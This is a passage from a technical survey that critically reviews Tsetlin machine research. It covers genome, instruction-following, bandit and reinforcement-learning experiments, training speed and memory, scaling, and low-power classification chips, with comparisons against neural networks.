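### Genomes, instructions and digits

The graph machine suits genomes better than it suits reviews, because short runs of letters carry much of the information in a genome. Granmo and colleagues took the first 500 letters of 8,995 genetic sequences from five viruses (influenza A, SARS-CoV-2, dengue, Zika and rotavirus). They cut each sequence into groups of three letters and trained several models to identify the virus.

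| Model | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Graph machine, one layer | 59.81% | 62 s |
| Graph machine, two layers | 95.14% | 84 s |
| LSTM | 87.29% | 26 s |
| BiLSTM | 92.69% | 50 s |
| GRU | 94.05% | 25 s |
| BiLSTM-CNN | 95.44% | 33 s |
| Graph convolutional network | 96.35% | 226 s |

All the models below the graph machines are neural networks. The second layer adds 35 points, the clearest evidence that messages between nodes can be useful. Accuracy rose further, to 96.99%, with 25,000 training sequences. It fell with longer sequences, from 95.88% at 1,000 letters to 92.99% at 6,000.

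The graph machine trained about 2.5 times faster than the graph network, a result the paper emphasises. But BiLSTM-CNN trained about 2.6 times faster than the graph machine and was slightly more accurate. The comparison leaves out the usual way to identify a virus, which is to search a database for the closest known sequence.

Tsetlin machines beat neural networks by the largest margin on a test of following instructions. Commands in everyday English change a row of five pictures step by step, by swapping two pictures, removing one or bringing it back, and the model has to work out which picture ends up where. The three actions appear in more than 9,000 different wordings, and some commands, such as "undo that", make sense only if the model uses earlier ones, a problem called *action coreference*.

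| Method | Three commands | Five commands |
|---|---|---|
| Graph machine | 64.14% | 57.92% |
| REINFORCE | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Randomised beam search | 65.8% | 37.1% |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 62.6% | 32.2% |

The graph machine leads by more than 20 points on the longer sequences, but the older methods' scores come from a 2017 paper in which the task was harder. Those methods had to learn to translate the commands into small programs, and only the final row of pictures indicated whether a program was right. The graph machine is a supervised classifier, trained on labelled answers from a modified version of the data. Its input represents each command as a connection between two nodes, which stand for the row before and after the action. If the nodes include the correct intermediate rows, much of the work of tracking the pictures is already done. The experiment shows that clauses can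 use the wording of commands, but it doesn't rank the graph machine against the older methods, let alone against current language models, which can follow commands like these without special training.

Granmo and colleagues also tested the graph machine on a version of the MNIST digits in which each image is a graph of irregular patches. With 60,000 clauses, it scored 89.24%, compared with 75.62% for ChebNet and 91.11% for MoNet, two neural networks for graphs whose results date from 2016. The graph machine scored about nine points higher on ordinary MNIST images.

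### One dataset, two scores for the same rival

A recommendation test shows how much a comparison can depend on a single baseline. The models predict Amazon customers' ratings from the customer, the product and the product category. To test how errors in the data affect the models, Granmo and colleagues expanded the dataset tenfold and added different amounts of noise.

With 20% noise, Hnilov reports these scores:

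| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy machine | 85.22% |
| Graph machine | 78.17% |
| Graph convolutional network | 66.23% |
| Standard Tsetlin machine | 20.12% |

Only the fuzzy machine's score is new. The others match those in an earlier version of the graph paper. On these figures, the fuzzy machine scores 19 points higher than the neural network, and Hnilov attributes its robustness to partial matching.

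In the May 2026 version of their paper, Granmo and colleagues report 83.45% for the graph network at the same noise level. This cuts the fuzzy machine's lead to 1.8 points and puts the network above the 78.17% reported for the graph machine in the earlier version. The network's 17-point jump between versions most likely reflects how it was set up or trained.

Partial matching may still help with noise, because the fuzzy machine beat the graph machine at every noise level tested. But the dataset is a weak basis for any ranking. If the tenfold expansion copied records before the training-test split, versions of the same record could appear in both sets, and a model could do well by memorising them. That would fit the best models' accuracies of about 99% at almost no noise.

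### What clause learners do not attempt

All the tasks above involve choosing from a fixed list of answers. Nobody appears to have published a Tsetlin machine that writes open-ended text, translates between languages, or reasons through a problem in steps that aren't fixed in advance, as current language models do when they write a program or prove a theorem.

In 2018, Granmo sketched a recurrent Tsetlin machine that would receive its own previous output along with each new input. *A Relational Tsetlin Machine with Applications to Natural Language Understanding* (2021) adds variables to clauses, so that one rule can cover many people or objects, and uses these clauses to answer questions within a closed domain. The embedding machine by Bhattarai and colleagues comes closest to learning the way language models do, because it predicts hidden words from unlabelled text. But it predicts only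 whether a word occurs somewhere in a document, so its output is an unordered set of words.

Predicting the next word would be much more demanding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a context of only 100 words, a machine that encoded word positions would have 5 million features and 10 million literals. A thousand clauses would need 10 billion counters, or about 10 gigabytes at one byte each, and those clauses would have to distinguish among 50,000 possible next words. Hypervectors could shrink the input, at the risk of collisions, but they would not provide a representation of the whole passage that each new word can change, which language models build up over many layers. The graph machine can combine information over as many steps as it has layers, and its published experiments on text use two layers.

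## Experiments on sequential decisions and reinforcement learning

In the image and text experiments, the learner saw the right answer for every training example. In many real decisions, the decision-maker sees only the outcome of the option chosen. A lender finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, and a doctor sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

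The *contextual bandit* is the simplest model of this problem. In each round, the learner sees a situation (the context), picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward for that arm alone. Its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next, as it does in *reinforcement learning*. In a game, for example, a move changes the positions that follow, and the reward may come many moves later.

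### Exploring with clauses

A bandit learner that always picks the arm that looks best may never find a better one, so it also has to explore. Seraj and colleagues gave each arm its own Tsetlin machine, which predicts whether the arm will yield a reward in a given context, and tested two ways of exploring.

The first method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random arm with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise picks the arm whose machine predicts the best result. It is simple, but it explores hopeless arms as often as promising ones.

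The second, Thompson sampling, explores an arm more when there is less evidence about it. Before each choice, the program draws a random sample from each arm's past results, with repeats allowed and as many draws as there are results. It trains a new Tsetlin machine on each sample and picks the arm whose machine predicts the highest chance of success.

Suppose an arm has paid off in two of three tries. If we ignore the context, three draws with replacement from those results will all be successes 30% of the time and all be failures 4% of the time. The arm's apparent value therefore varies a lot between samples, and the learner will sometimes try it even if another arm has a better record. After hundreds of tries, the samples are much alike, and the learner picks the arm only if its record suggests it is the best.

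Thompson sampling makes it harder to claim that Tsetlin machines are readable, because every decision comes from newly trained machines. Two loan applicants in consecutive rounds would be judged by different clauses, partly because of the random samples. A lender could save the clauses behind each decision, but it would have no single list of rules to publish or audit. Training also takes a lot of computation, since the program trains 10,000 machines for ten arms and 1,000 rounds.

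### Nine datasets, one right answer each

Seraj and colleagues compared the two versions with four other methods:

| Learner | How it explores |
|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | epsilon-greedy |
| Tsetlin machine | Thompson sampling |
| Decision tree (Tree Bootstrap) | Thompson sampling |
| Linear model (Linear UCB) | adds a bonus for arms whose rewards are uncertain |
| Neural network | epsilon-greedy |
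| Logistic regression | epsilon-greedy |

Seven of the nine tests are ordinary classification datasets, including Iris (flower measurements), breast-cancer records, MNIST and the noisy XOR problem. Each class becomes an arm, and the learner receives a reward of 1 for picking the right class and 0 otherwise. The other two tests imitate recommender systems, one for films and one for articles.

The Tsetlin machine with Thompson sampling earned the highest reward on eight datasets. Linear UCB beat it on Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest from map data. Such tests usually measure *regret*, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Seraj and colleagues define regret but plot only mean reward over 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs without error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are. On MNIST,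 no method's mean reward reached 0.8, whereas Tsetlin machines achieve 98% accuracy with 60,000 labelled images.

The comparison also varies the learner and the exploration method together. The winning Tsetlin machine used Thompson sampling, while the neural network and logistic regression used only epsilon-greedy. A neural network with Thompson sampling might have done better than the one Seraj and colleagues tested. They call the Tsetlin machine's performance with epsilon-greedy only "competitive". The result against Tree Bootstrap is the most informative because both methods explore in the same way. It suggests that clauses learn faster than a decision tree from a few hundred results.

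Bandit problems made from classification datasets are easier than real ones in several ways. Each context has one right arm, and choosing it always gives a reward. In practice, a good treatment sometimes fails and most people ignore even a well-chosen advertisement, so a learner needs many tries to tell a good arm from a bad one. When there are only two arms, as with the breast-cancer records, a reward of 0 shows that the other arm was right, so the problem is hardly a bandit problem. These learners, which have a separate model for each arm, do not exploit this. Examples from small datasets also repeat often. Iris has 150 flowers, so each appears about seven times in 1,000 rounds.

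The recommender tests share the first of these simplifications. For the film data, Seraj and colleagues used a standard factorisation of users' ratings to estimate how much each user would like each of ten films. Recommending the film with the highest estimate gives a reward of 1, and recommending any other gives 0. Users' tastes stay the same throughout the test, and users don't react to earlier recommendations.

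Performance held up when Seraj and colleagues varied the number of bits per feature, so the conversion to bits seems to matter less than one might expect. However, their machines were large for such small problems, with 1,200 clauses for the four measurements in Iris and 5,000 for MNIST. They also do not prove a limit on regret. Linear UCB's regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, but only if the expected reward is a linear function of the features.

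### Counting votes to estimate value

Reinforcement learning usually relies on estimates of *value*, the total reward the learner can expect from a given situation onwards. In a maze where every step gives a reward of -1, the value of a cell under the best policy is minus the number of steps to the exit. A learner with accurate values only has to move to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

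The regression Tsetlin machine can represent values because its output is proportional to the number of clauses that fire. If values run from −40 to 0 and T is 400, each firing clause adds 0.1, so a cell 12 steps from the exit needs 280 firing clauses. Someone has to set the range by hand because there are no training data to supply it.

The learner also has no list of correct values to train on. It makes its own targets from its current estimates, a method called *bootstrapping* (the name also refers to the resampling in the bandit experiments, which is unrelated). After moving from one cell to the next, it adds the reward for the step to its estimate for the new cell, and shifts the old cell's estimate part of the way towards the result:

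new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for next cell − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. If the old estimate is −12 and the next cell's is −10, the target is −1 − 10 = −11. With α = 0.05, the estimate should rise by 0.05, to −11.95.

A neural network can make this change by adjusting its weights slightly. In the Tsetlin machine above, the smallest possible change is 0.1, so an increase of 0.05 would have no effect. One solution is to make a change of 0.1 with a probability that gives the right average, in this case half the time.

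A harder problem is that the early targets are wrong. Initial estimates are arbitrary, and accurate values spread backwards from the exit only gradually, so the machine spends much of its training learning values that it later has to unlearn. Tsetlin automata can be slow to unlearn, because dropping a settled literal can take up to 128 steps with the usual eight-bit counters. This slowness helps when labels are fixed and somewhat noisy, but it delays learning when the targets keep moving. Moving targets also make neural networks harder to train, so deep Q-networks, which learn values for video games, commonly take their targets from an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

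### Finding the way through a grid

The researchers tested these ideas on *gridworlds*, small mazes made of square cells, starting with grids of 3 by 6 and 5 by 7 cells. The learner wandered at random and used a model of the maze to look up where each move would lead. In the examples the researchers show, the learner found the best move from every cell.

The harder test was a 10-by-10 grid with internal walls. Here the learner had no such model and learned *on-policy*, from the route it was following. It estimated a value for each combination of cell and move. Shrinking the counters to three, four or five bits helped greatly, whereas seven or eight bits delayed success by several orders of magnitude.

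A Tsetlin machine with 8,000 clauses needed about 4,000 attempts to find the shortest path. A neural network with two hidden layers of five units each needed fewer than 200 at its highest learning rate, but at that rate it didn't reliably settle on the path afterwards.

Multi-step updates closed most of this gap. The learner adds up the actual rewards of several steps before using its own estimate, rather than relying on that estimate after one step. Two-step updates cut the number of attempts to about 1,400, and five-step updates cut it to about 250. Updates that span more steps carry information about the exit back through the maze faster, and their targets depend less on estimates that may be wrong. The researchers combined multi-step updates with settings that favour frequent patterns, meaning clauses that match many situations, so that what the learner learns in one cell also affects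 others. The neural network gained little from multi-step updates, perhaps because it was already learning quickly.

The Tsetlin machine caught up with a neural network that was very small, as the researchers acknowledge. With the same 24 input bits, the network would have about 160 weights, while the Tsetlin machine had 384,000 counters. The maze has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so a table of 400 numbers could hold every value exactly. The experiment shows that clauses can learn from moving targets, but a maze this small can't test whether they generalise in a problem too big for a table.

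To make the smaller machines' policies readable, the researchers drew a map with the number of firing clauses in each cell and arrows towards higher numbers. The map is easy to follow, but it shows the machine's outputs and leaves out the clauses, so one could draw the same kind of map for a neural network.

### CartPole, MountainCar and Pong

Two master's theses used standard test problems. In CartPole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In MountainCar, the learner has to rock an underpowered car back and forth in a valley until the car has enough speed to reach a flag on the hill.

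In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with the Regression Tsetlin Machine*, Varma (2022) gave each action its own regression machine and counted a CartPole game as won if the pole stayed up for more than 195 time steps. The best machines, with 1,000 integer-weighted clauses, won 20% of games. Plain machines with 1,000 or 2,000 clauses won 10% to 12%, and machines with 500 clauses won none. On MountainCar, every Tsetlin machine scored 0%, but so did Varma's baseline neural network, which suggests a problem with the training set-up as well.

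The Booleanisation may explain much of this failure. Varma split the range of each measurement into bins and set one bit for the bin that contained the current value. But the procedure printed in the thesis first takes the absolute value of the measurement, so a pole leaning five degrees to the left produces the same bits as one leaning five degrees to the right. Velocities lose their direction too. A simple way to solve MountainCar is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, but no clause can express this rule without the sign of the velocity. The CartPole bins are also too wide for speed. Eight bins cover −100 to 100, so each is 25 units wide, but speeds in the game seldom exceed a few units. If the program followed the printed procedure, any learner would have had great difficulty with these inputs.

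Varma found the clauses hard to interpret because approximating values took so many of them, and suggested using a classifier that chooses actions directly. *The Potential and Limitations of the Tsetlin Machine in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis from Agder, used this approach with a multiclass Tsetlin machine. It also trained machines to copy the actions of expert players in CartPole, which turns the problem into ordinary classification. The Tsetlin machine solved CartPole but not the video game Pong, although it scored several points in many Pong test games and won some.

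Copying an expert suits a Tsetlin machine well because it avoids both moving targets and numerical values. But the machine needs a good expert, and it is trained to agree with that expert rather than to succeed at the task.

### Other readable policies

Other rule-based methods compete with Tsetlin machines. *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of each action by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, much as a Tsetlin machine with weighted clauses does. It uses only ten rules per action. One of its MountainCar rules subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right if the car is stationary or moving left, because such a push would waste the car's momentum.

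Their rules are learned quite differently from clauses. When new experience arrives, the program removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights, and searches for the new rule that would best reduce the remaining error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. A bad rule can therefore disappear in one step, whereas a Tsetlin machine has to move its counters back one state at a time. The search also chooses thresholds from the data, so the bins don't have to be fixed in advance.

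Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven small problems. Higher scores are better in this selection:

| Problem | Ten rules per action | Table of values | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 |
| Cliff walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 |
| Postman, 5-by-5 grid | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 |
| Postman, 7-by-7 grid | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 |

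The rules generally match the neural network, which is impressive for so short a model. They do much worse on Taxi, where the learner has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. They also say that the rules outperform the other methods on several problems, but most of those results are ties or differences much smaller than the variation between runs. A plain table does about as well as the rules or better on almost every problem, so these problems, like the gridworlds, are small enough to solve by listing every situation.

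Like the clauses of a Tsetlin machine, these rules can be misleading when read one at a time. One blackjack rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of taking no more cards when the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has at most 20. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a hint that a player with 20 might do better to take another card. But standard strategy is to stop at 20, and another of their rules adds 0.349 to the value of stopping there.

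A newer design uses rules only to choose actions, not to estimate values. *Actor-critic* methods split the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values and is needed only during training. In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use rules for the actor and a neural network for the critic. They report that this design matches or exceeds standard methods on seven problems. An opaque critic does not make the final policy opaque, since the actor's rules alone choose each action. A Tsetlin machine could in principle serve as the actor, and would then no longer need hundreds of clauses to represent a single number.

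Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) come even closer to a policy made of clauses in *Neural DNF-MT*. To get the benefits of gradient descent, they train a specially structured neural network with actor-critic methods, then translate it into logical rules that a person can read and edit.

Training a decision tree to make sequential decisions can be hard without a neural network. The usual approach is to train a network first and then fit a tree to imitate it. If the tree then makes the decisions, reading it is not a post-hoc explanation, but the tree that best imitates the network may not earn the most reward. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) therefore studies methods that train trees directly on the reward.

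In these methods the learner builds a tree by choosing which questions to ask. In a grid of four cells, for example, it might ask whether it is in the left half, then move right if the answer is yes and down if it is no. To produce a valid tree, the learner must act only on the answers to its questions. It therefore cannot tell the cells apart before its first question, although they differ in value. Kohler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often failed to find the best tree, even on very simple problems where they knew what it was. It succeeded consistently on problems where nothing relevant was hidden, which supports their explanation that hidden information causes the failures.

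A Tsetlin machine reads all the features at once, so it doesn't face this obstacle. Its difficulties in the gridworld came from slow unlearning and the number of clauses each value required, and both problems look easier to fix.

### The distance to neural agents

Apart from Pong, the reinforcement learning experiments with Tsetlin machines used mazes of at most 100 cells or problems with two to four measurements. By 2015, deep Q-networks could play Pong and many other Atari games well directly from screen pixels. Neural agents have since beaten the best human players at Go, and reinforcement learning now helps train language models that carry out long programming tasks. All these problems have far too many possible situations to list in a table, and they require the learner to recognise useful patterns in raw input, where Tsetlin machines are weakest.

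Logical rules can contribute to harder games when combined with a neural network. *BlendRL* (Shindo et al., 2025) combines neural and logical policies, and its agents outperformed both purely neural and purely logical agents on Atari games. However, the neural part of each decision is not interpretable.

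## Measurements of speed, memory and scale

Large Tsetlin machines are now practical to train. Those with tens of thousands of clauses per class train in a few hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). There is much less evidence that larger machines are more accurate than smaller ones.

### What a machine occupies in memory

At the usual one byte per counter, the flat MNIST model in the six-library comparison by Thambawita and colleagues takes

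10 classes × 2,000 clauses × 1,568 literals × 1 byte = 31,360,000 bytes, or about 30 MiB

Their film-review model has 20,000 clauses over 10,000 literals, so its 200 million counters take about 191 MiB. Training used 3,378 MiB of GPU memory in total, presumably because the training data and temporary results also need space.

These models are fairly large. Thirty MiB would hold nearly 8 million ordinary neural-network weights, while LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST with some 60,000. Convolutional clauses need less memory because they cover only a small window. With a 10-by-10 window, each clause has 272 literals, and the same number of clauses takes about 5 MiB. But the machine has to evaluate each clause at 361 positions. In the oldest library, one pass through MNIST took 7.4 seconds with weighted flat clauses and 354 seconds with weighted convolutional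 ones.

A trained machine needs only one bit per literal to record what each clause includes, which cuts the 30 MiB to under 4 MiB. Listing only the included literals can save more, since they typically make up about 1% of the total, according to *TsetlinKWS* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The paper used this method to compress a speech model almost tenfold.

The number of included literals also depends on the training settings. In experiments with 300 clauses per class on MNIST, *Inference Latency-Aware Tsetlin Machine Training* (2026) found that raising either T or s generally lengthened the clauses. Raising one while lowering the other gave similar accuracy, so a designer can compare settings with similar accuracy and choose the one with the fewest literals.

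### Ruling clauses out quickly

One false literal is enough to stop a clause from firing, so a program does not need to check every clause in full. In *Increasing the Inference and Learning Speed of Tsetlin Machines with Clause Indexing*, Gorji, Granmo and colleagues (2020) kept, for each literal, a list of the clauses that contain it. For a new example, the program goes through the false literals and crosses off every clause on their lists, and the remaining clauses fire.

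In the influenza example, the patient had a fever but no cough or rash, so the false literals are "cough", "rash" and "NOT fever". The list for "cough" rules out "fever AND cough", and the list for "rash" rules out "rash AND NOT cough". No clause contains "NOT fever". The remaining clause, "fever AND NOT rash", fires.

On MNIST with 20,000 clauses, each clause contained about 58 literals on average, and each literal's list contained about 740 clauses. Half of the 1,568 literals are false for any image, so the program reads about 580,000 list entries instead of testing up to 31 million literals. The speedup was smaller than these counts suggest, probably because an ordinary program can test many literals in one operation and stop at the first false one. Classification became up to 8 times faster and training up to 3.6 times faster. On film reviews, classification became up to 16 times faster,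 but training usually became slightly slower.

Gorji and colleagues estimate that indexing triples memory use. However, they count one row per feature in their two tables, and the tables need one per literal, so memory use looks closer to five times the original. Computing time still grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

### Keeping a GPU busy

A GPU can do thousands of small calculations at once, but the original algorithm gives it only a few at a time. Each example may change the clauses, so the program must update the counters before evaluating the next example.

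Abeyrathna, Bhattarai and colleagues (2020), in *Massively Parallel and Asynchronous Tsetlin Machine Architecture Supporting Almost Constant-Time Scaling*, trained every clause separately. During training, a clause depends on the others only through the vote sum, which sets its chance of receiving feedback, so the program stores a vote sum with each training example. Each clause uses the stored sum, receives feedback as usual, and corrects the sum if its output on that example has changed. The stored sums are usually a little out of date, because a clause that changes on one example may also have changed its output on others it has not yet revisited.

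With this method, training time on a GPU with 5,120 cores stayed almost constant as the number of clauses rose from 20 to 7,000. On six text tasks, the GPU was 1.7 to 49 times faster than a single CPU core running the indexed version. The method stores one extra bit per clause for every training example. For 20,000 clauses and 60,000 images, that comes to 150 million bytes, nearly five times the space the counters take.

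Abeyrathna and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. However, on one task, recognising newsgroup posts about an unfamiliar topic, the GPU version scored 79.0% and the plain CPU version 82.3%, a gap too large to be random variation between runs. The indexed CPU version, which always uses current vote sums, scored only 79.4%, so outdated sums are probably not the reason for the GPU version's lower score.

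The *torchtsetlin* library evaluates a whole batch of examples with the same clauses, adds up the changes due to each counter, and updates each counter once. If 20 examples each have a one-in-ten chance of lowering a counter, the library makes a single random draw for the total number of reductions, which averages 2.

With a batch of one, this is the original algorithm. With larger batches, the voting margin takes effect too late. Suppose the vote sum for a common pattern is just below T. Normally, one more matching clause closes the gap and feedback stops. In a batch of 100 similar examples, every example uses the old sum, so any of them can still trigger feedback, and the clauses may push the sum past T.

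### The November 2026 timings

Thambawita and colleagues timed the libraries on one computer with an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer GPU from 2020. These are the seconds needed for one pass through the training data:

| Benchmark | Best earlier GPU library | *torchtsetlin*, batches of 16 or 32 | *torchtsetlin*, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flat clauses | 3.44 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional clauses | 9.53 | 4.65 | 3.99 |
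| Film reviews | 21.2 | 4.07 | 1.94 |
| California house prices | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.031 |

With batches of 100, *torchtsetlin* was 2.4 to 10.9 times faster than the best earlier GPU library on all but the two smallest benchmarks. However, the *torchtsetlin* documentation recommends batches of 16 to 64. With batches of 16 or 32, the speedup ranged from 1.3 times on house prices to 5.2 times on film reviews. On the two smallest benchmarks, a library running on 16 CPU threads was fastest.

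The number of clauses now makes little difference to training time on a GPU. Five passes through MNIST, with a test after each, took 1.9 seconds with 10 clauses per class and 3.0 seconds with 5,000. The same increase in clauses raised the single-threaded CPU library's time from 9 seconds to 422.

*torchtsetlin* trains slowly without a GPU. One pass through MNIST took 69.6 seconds on 16 threads, compared with 9.3 seconds on one thread for the old C library. The C code packs many literals into each operation, which general-purpose tensor software can't do in small batches. But once trained, *torchtsetlin* classified the MNIST test images faster than any other CPU library.

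Using fewer clauses also saves time. Hnilov trained a fuzzy machine with one clause per class on film reviews, and 1,000 rounds took 399 seconds on one CPU thread. A machine with about 50 strict weighted clauses per class took 14,362 seconds on the same hardware, 36 times as long, and reached a similar peak accuracy. The advertised speed-up of 316 times compares the fuzzy machine on 32 threads with the strict one on a single thread.

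All these timings compare Tsetlin machines with each other, so they can't show whether a Tsetlin machine trains faster than an equally accurate neural network.

### When batches become too large

The largest batch that preserves accuracy depends on the task. On a small image version of the XOR problem, a convolutional machine with 40 clauses reached about 99.6% with batches of up to 50. Accuracy fell to 92.5% with batches of 100, 75.8% with 200 and 60.5% with 500. On MNIST, flat machines worked with batches of up to 512 but scored only 71% to 81% with 1,024. Convolutional machines lost less than a percentage point at that size.

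Training with very large batches also took longer overall, because the machine needed more passes through the data. With 64,000 clauses per class, the convolutional machine took 1.75 GPU hours to reach its best round with batches of 16, and 14.1 hours with batches of 1,024. Very small batches were slow too. A flat machine of the same size took 13.9 hours when it updated after every image and 1.35 hours with batches of 16.

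If batches above 64 are no faster, that could become an obstacle to training much larger Tsetlin machines. Developers often train a neural network on many GPUs by dividing a large batch among them, which would then gain little speed. Dividing the clauses among the GPUs might work better, since the GPUs would need to exchange only the clauses' votes.

### Does a larger machine become more accurate?

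The same experiments varied the number of clauses from 1,000 to 64,000 per class, with T rising in proportion. With 64,000 clauses per class, a flat MNIST machine has about a billion counters. For batches of up to 64, the accuracy of the convolutional machines stayed between 99.02% and 99.29% at every size. The gap between those two figures is 27 of the 10,000 test images, and it may be due to chance because each figure comes from a single run.

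MNIST is too easy to show whether the extra clauses are useful. A machine with 1,000 clauses per class misreads about 100 digits, some of which are hard even for people to read. The experiment shows that a very large machine can train successfully.

On the harder images of CIFAR-10, however, going from 2,000 to 64,000 clauses raised one machine's accuracy from 64.5% to 75.4%, which is about 7% fewer errors for each doubling. If the trend continued, halving the errors would take about 700 times as many clauses, and a reader would have far more of them to go through.

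Researchers have found *scaling laws* for neural language models. These are smooth curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size and to the amounts of training data and computation used. The curves hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small models to forecast how well much larger ones will perform. Nobody appears to have published such a law for Tsetlin machines.

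The virus experiments by Granmo and colleagues come closest. With five viruses to tell apart, the graph machine's errors fell steadily as clauses were added:

| Clauses | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90.52% | 9.48% |
| 700 | 92.72% | 7.28% |
| 1,000 | 93.85% | 6.15% |
| 2,000 | 95.14% | 4.86% |

Doubling the number of clauses from 500 to 1,000 removed 35% of the errors, and doubling it again to 2,000 removed 21% of those remaining. Under a simple power law, the usual form of a scaling law, each doubling would remove the same share. In any case, a fourfold range of clause counts is too narrow to establish a scaling law.

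Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 25,000 sequences also raised accuracy, from 94.55% to 96.99%, cutting the error rate by 45%. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since each pass through a larger dataset includes more updates.

Abeyrathna and colleagues also found that more clauses gave better predictions of bicycle rentals, but across their datasets, going beyond 7,000 clauses brought no significant improvement. Adding clauses often helps up to a point, but nobody can yet predict that point for a new task.

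### Chips for recognising images

*An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured energy use of a manufactured Tsetlin machine chip. The chip holds 128 convolutional clauses shared among ten classes, and the whole model takes up 5,632 bytes. It classifies 60,300 images a second, using 8.6 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per image.

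The comparison is with three manufactured neural chips tested on MNIST. A smaller process size means finer circuitry, which generally uses less energy.

| Model on the chip | Process | Energy per image | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network, analogue | 28 nm | 3.32 nJ | 97.9% |
| Tsetlin machine, digital | 65 nm | 8.6 nJ | 97.42% |
| Spiking neural network, mixed-signal | 65 nm | 12.92 nJ | 95.35% |
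| Neural network with three-valued weights, mixed-signal | 40 nm | 180 nJ | 97.1% |

The Tsetlin machine does well here, especially for a chip with older circuitry. The analogue neural chip is more accurate and uses less than half the energy, but digital chips are less sensitive to temperature and voltage and easier to build into other products. The 8.6 nanojoules cover only the core of the chip. This excludes the energy another processor used to convert the images to bits beforehand, and including the chip's connections to the test board would raise the figure to about 21 nanojoules.

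An earlier version of the design, on a reprogrammable chip, used 13,300 nanojoules per image, about 1,500 times as much. The earlier version could also train on the chip, but a gap this large still shows that energy use depends strongly on the hardware.

Tunheim and colleagues also estimate that a chip for CIFAR-10 colour photographs would use 1.9 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per image at 79% accuracy. A neural network chip from 2019 used 3.8 microjoules and reached 86%. The Tsetlin chip would use half the energy but make 1.5 times as many errors. The 79% estimate seems optimistic, since Granmo's similar four-machine composite scored 75.1% with twice as many clauses.

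Tsetlin machines can also be very small. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (Qin, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes one on a bendable chip with 6,800 logic gates. It recognised digits in 8-by-8-pixel images with 98.5% accuracy.

### Listening for keywords

A device that listens constantly for a spoken command has to run on very little power. The *TsetlinKWS* design by Lin and colleagues distinguishes ten command words, silence and other speech, using 16.58 microwatts. That is an estimate for a chip at 0.7 volts, scaled down from a design-tool result of 40.8 microwatts at 1.2 volts. They compare it with four neural chips:

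| Model | Total power | Energy per decision, adjusted to 65 nm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TsetlinKWS* | 16.58 µW | 191 nJ | 87.35% |
| Neural network with three-valued weights | 3.8 µW | 89.3 nJ | 90.6% |
| BC-ResNet | 2.2 µW | 48.3 nJ | 94.3% |
| LSTM | 16.11 µW | 96.2 nJ | 90.87% |
| ΔGRU | 7.36 µW | 100.7 nJ | 89.5% |

The energy column covers only the classifier, not the circuits that turn sound into features. All four neural chips are more accurate than *TsetlinKWS* and use less energy. BC-ResNet makes fewer than half as many errors.

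*TsetlinKWS* needs by far the fewest operations, equivalent to 907,000 AND gates per decision, while the most efficient neural chip by this measure needs 9.3 million. But nearly three-quarters of its classifier's power goes to memory, because its model takes 19.9 kilobytes and the neural models take 5.3 to 14.8. So needing few operations doesn't guarantee low energy use if the chip has to fetch a long list of clauses from memory.

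Lin and colleagues put most weight on the product of power, delay and chip area, where a lower score is better. *TsetlinKWS* scores 60.2, narrowly ahead of the LSTM chip at 66.5 and the ΔGRU chip at 69.9. The ΔGRU chip saves energy by skipping calculations when the sound has barely changed, but the comparison uses a setting that turns this feature off. *A 65nm 36nJ/Decision Bio-inspired Temporal-Sparsity-Aware Digital Keyword Spotting IC* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ΔGRU chip uses 36 nanojoules per decision. With that figure, the ΔGRU chip would probably score better than the Tsetlin chip.

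Tsetlin automata, which are simple counters, may also be useful in other kinds of model. *TsetlinWiSARD* (2026) uses them to train a network made of lookup tables instead of clauses. On a reprogrammable chip, the network trained with at least 93% less delay and 64% less power than both a Tsetlin machine and a convolutional neural network.

### The company's figures

Literal Labs advertises a 54-fold advantage in speed and a 52-fold advantage in energy use. According to its *Benchmarks & use cases*, these figures come from MLPerf Tiny, a standard set of tests for small devices, and compare the company's results with the best published neural-network result on identical hardware. Tech.eu's *From ARM to Edge AI disruptor* (2025) repeats the figures without testing them.

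The two numbers are probably not independent evidence. A processor that draws roughly constant power uses energy in proportion to its running time, so a program that runs 54 times faster will also use about 54 times less energy. All entrants in MLPerf Tiny's main division also run the same reference network. If the company compared its model with one of those entries, part of the advantage could come from the network being larger than the task requires. The Tsetlin machine had no advantage this large over the neural chips described above.

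## Tests of whether people can read the clauses

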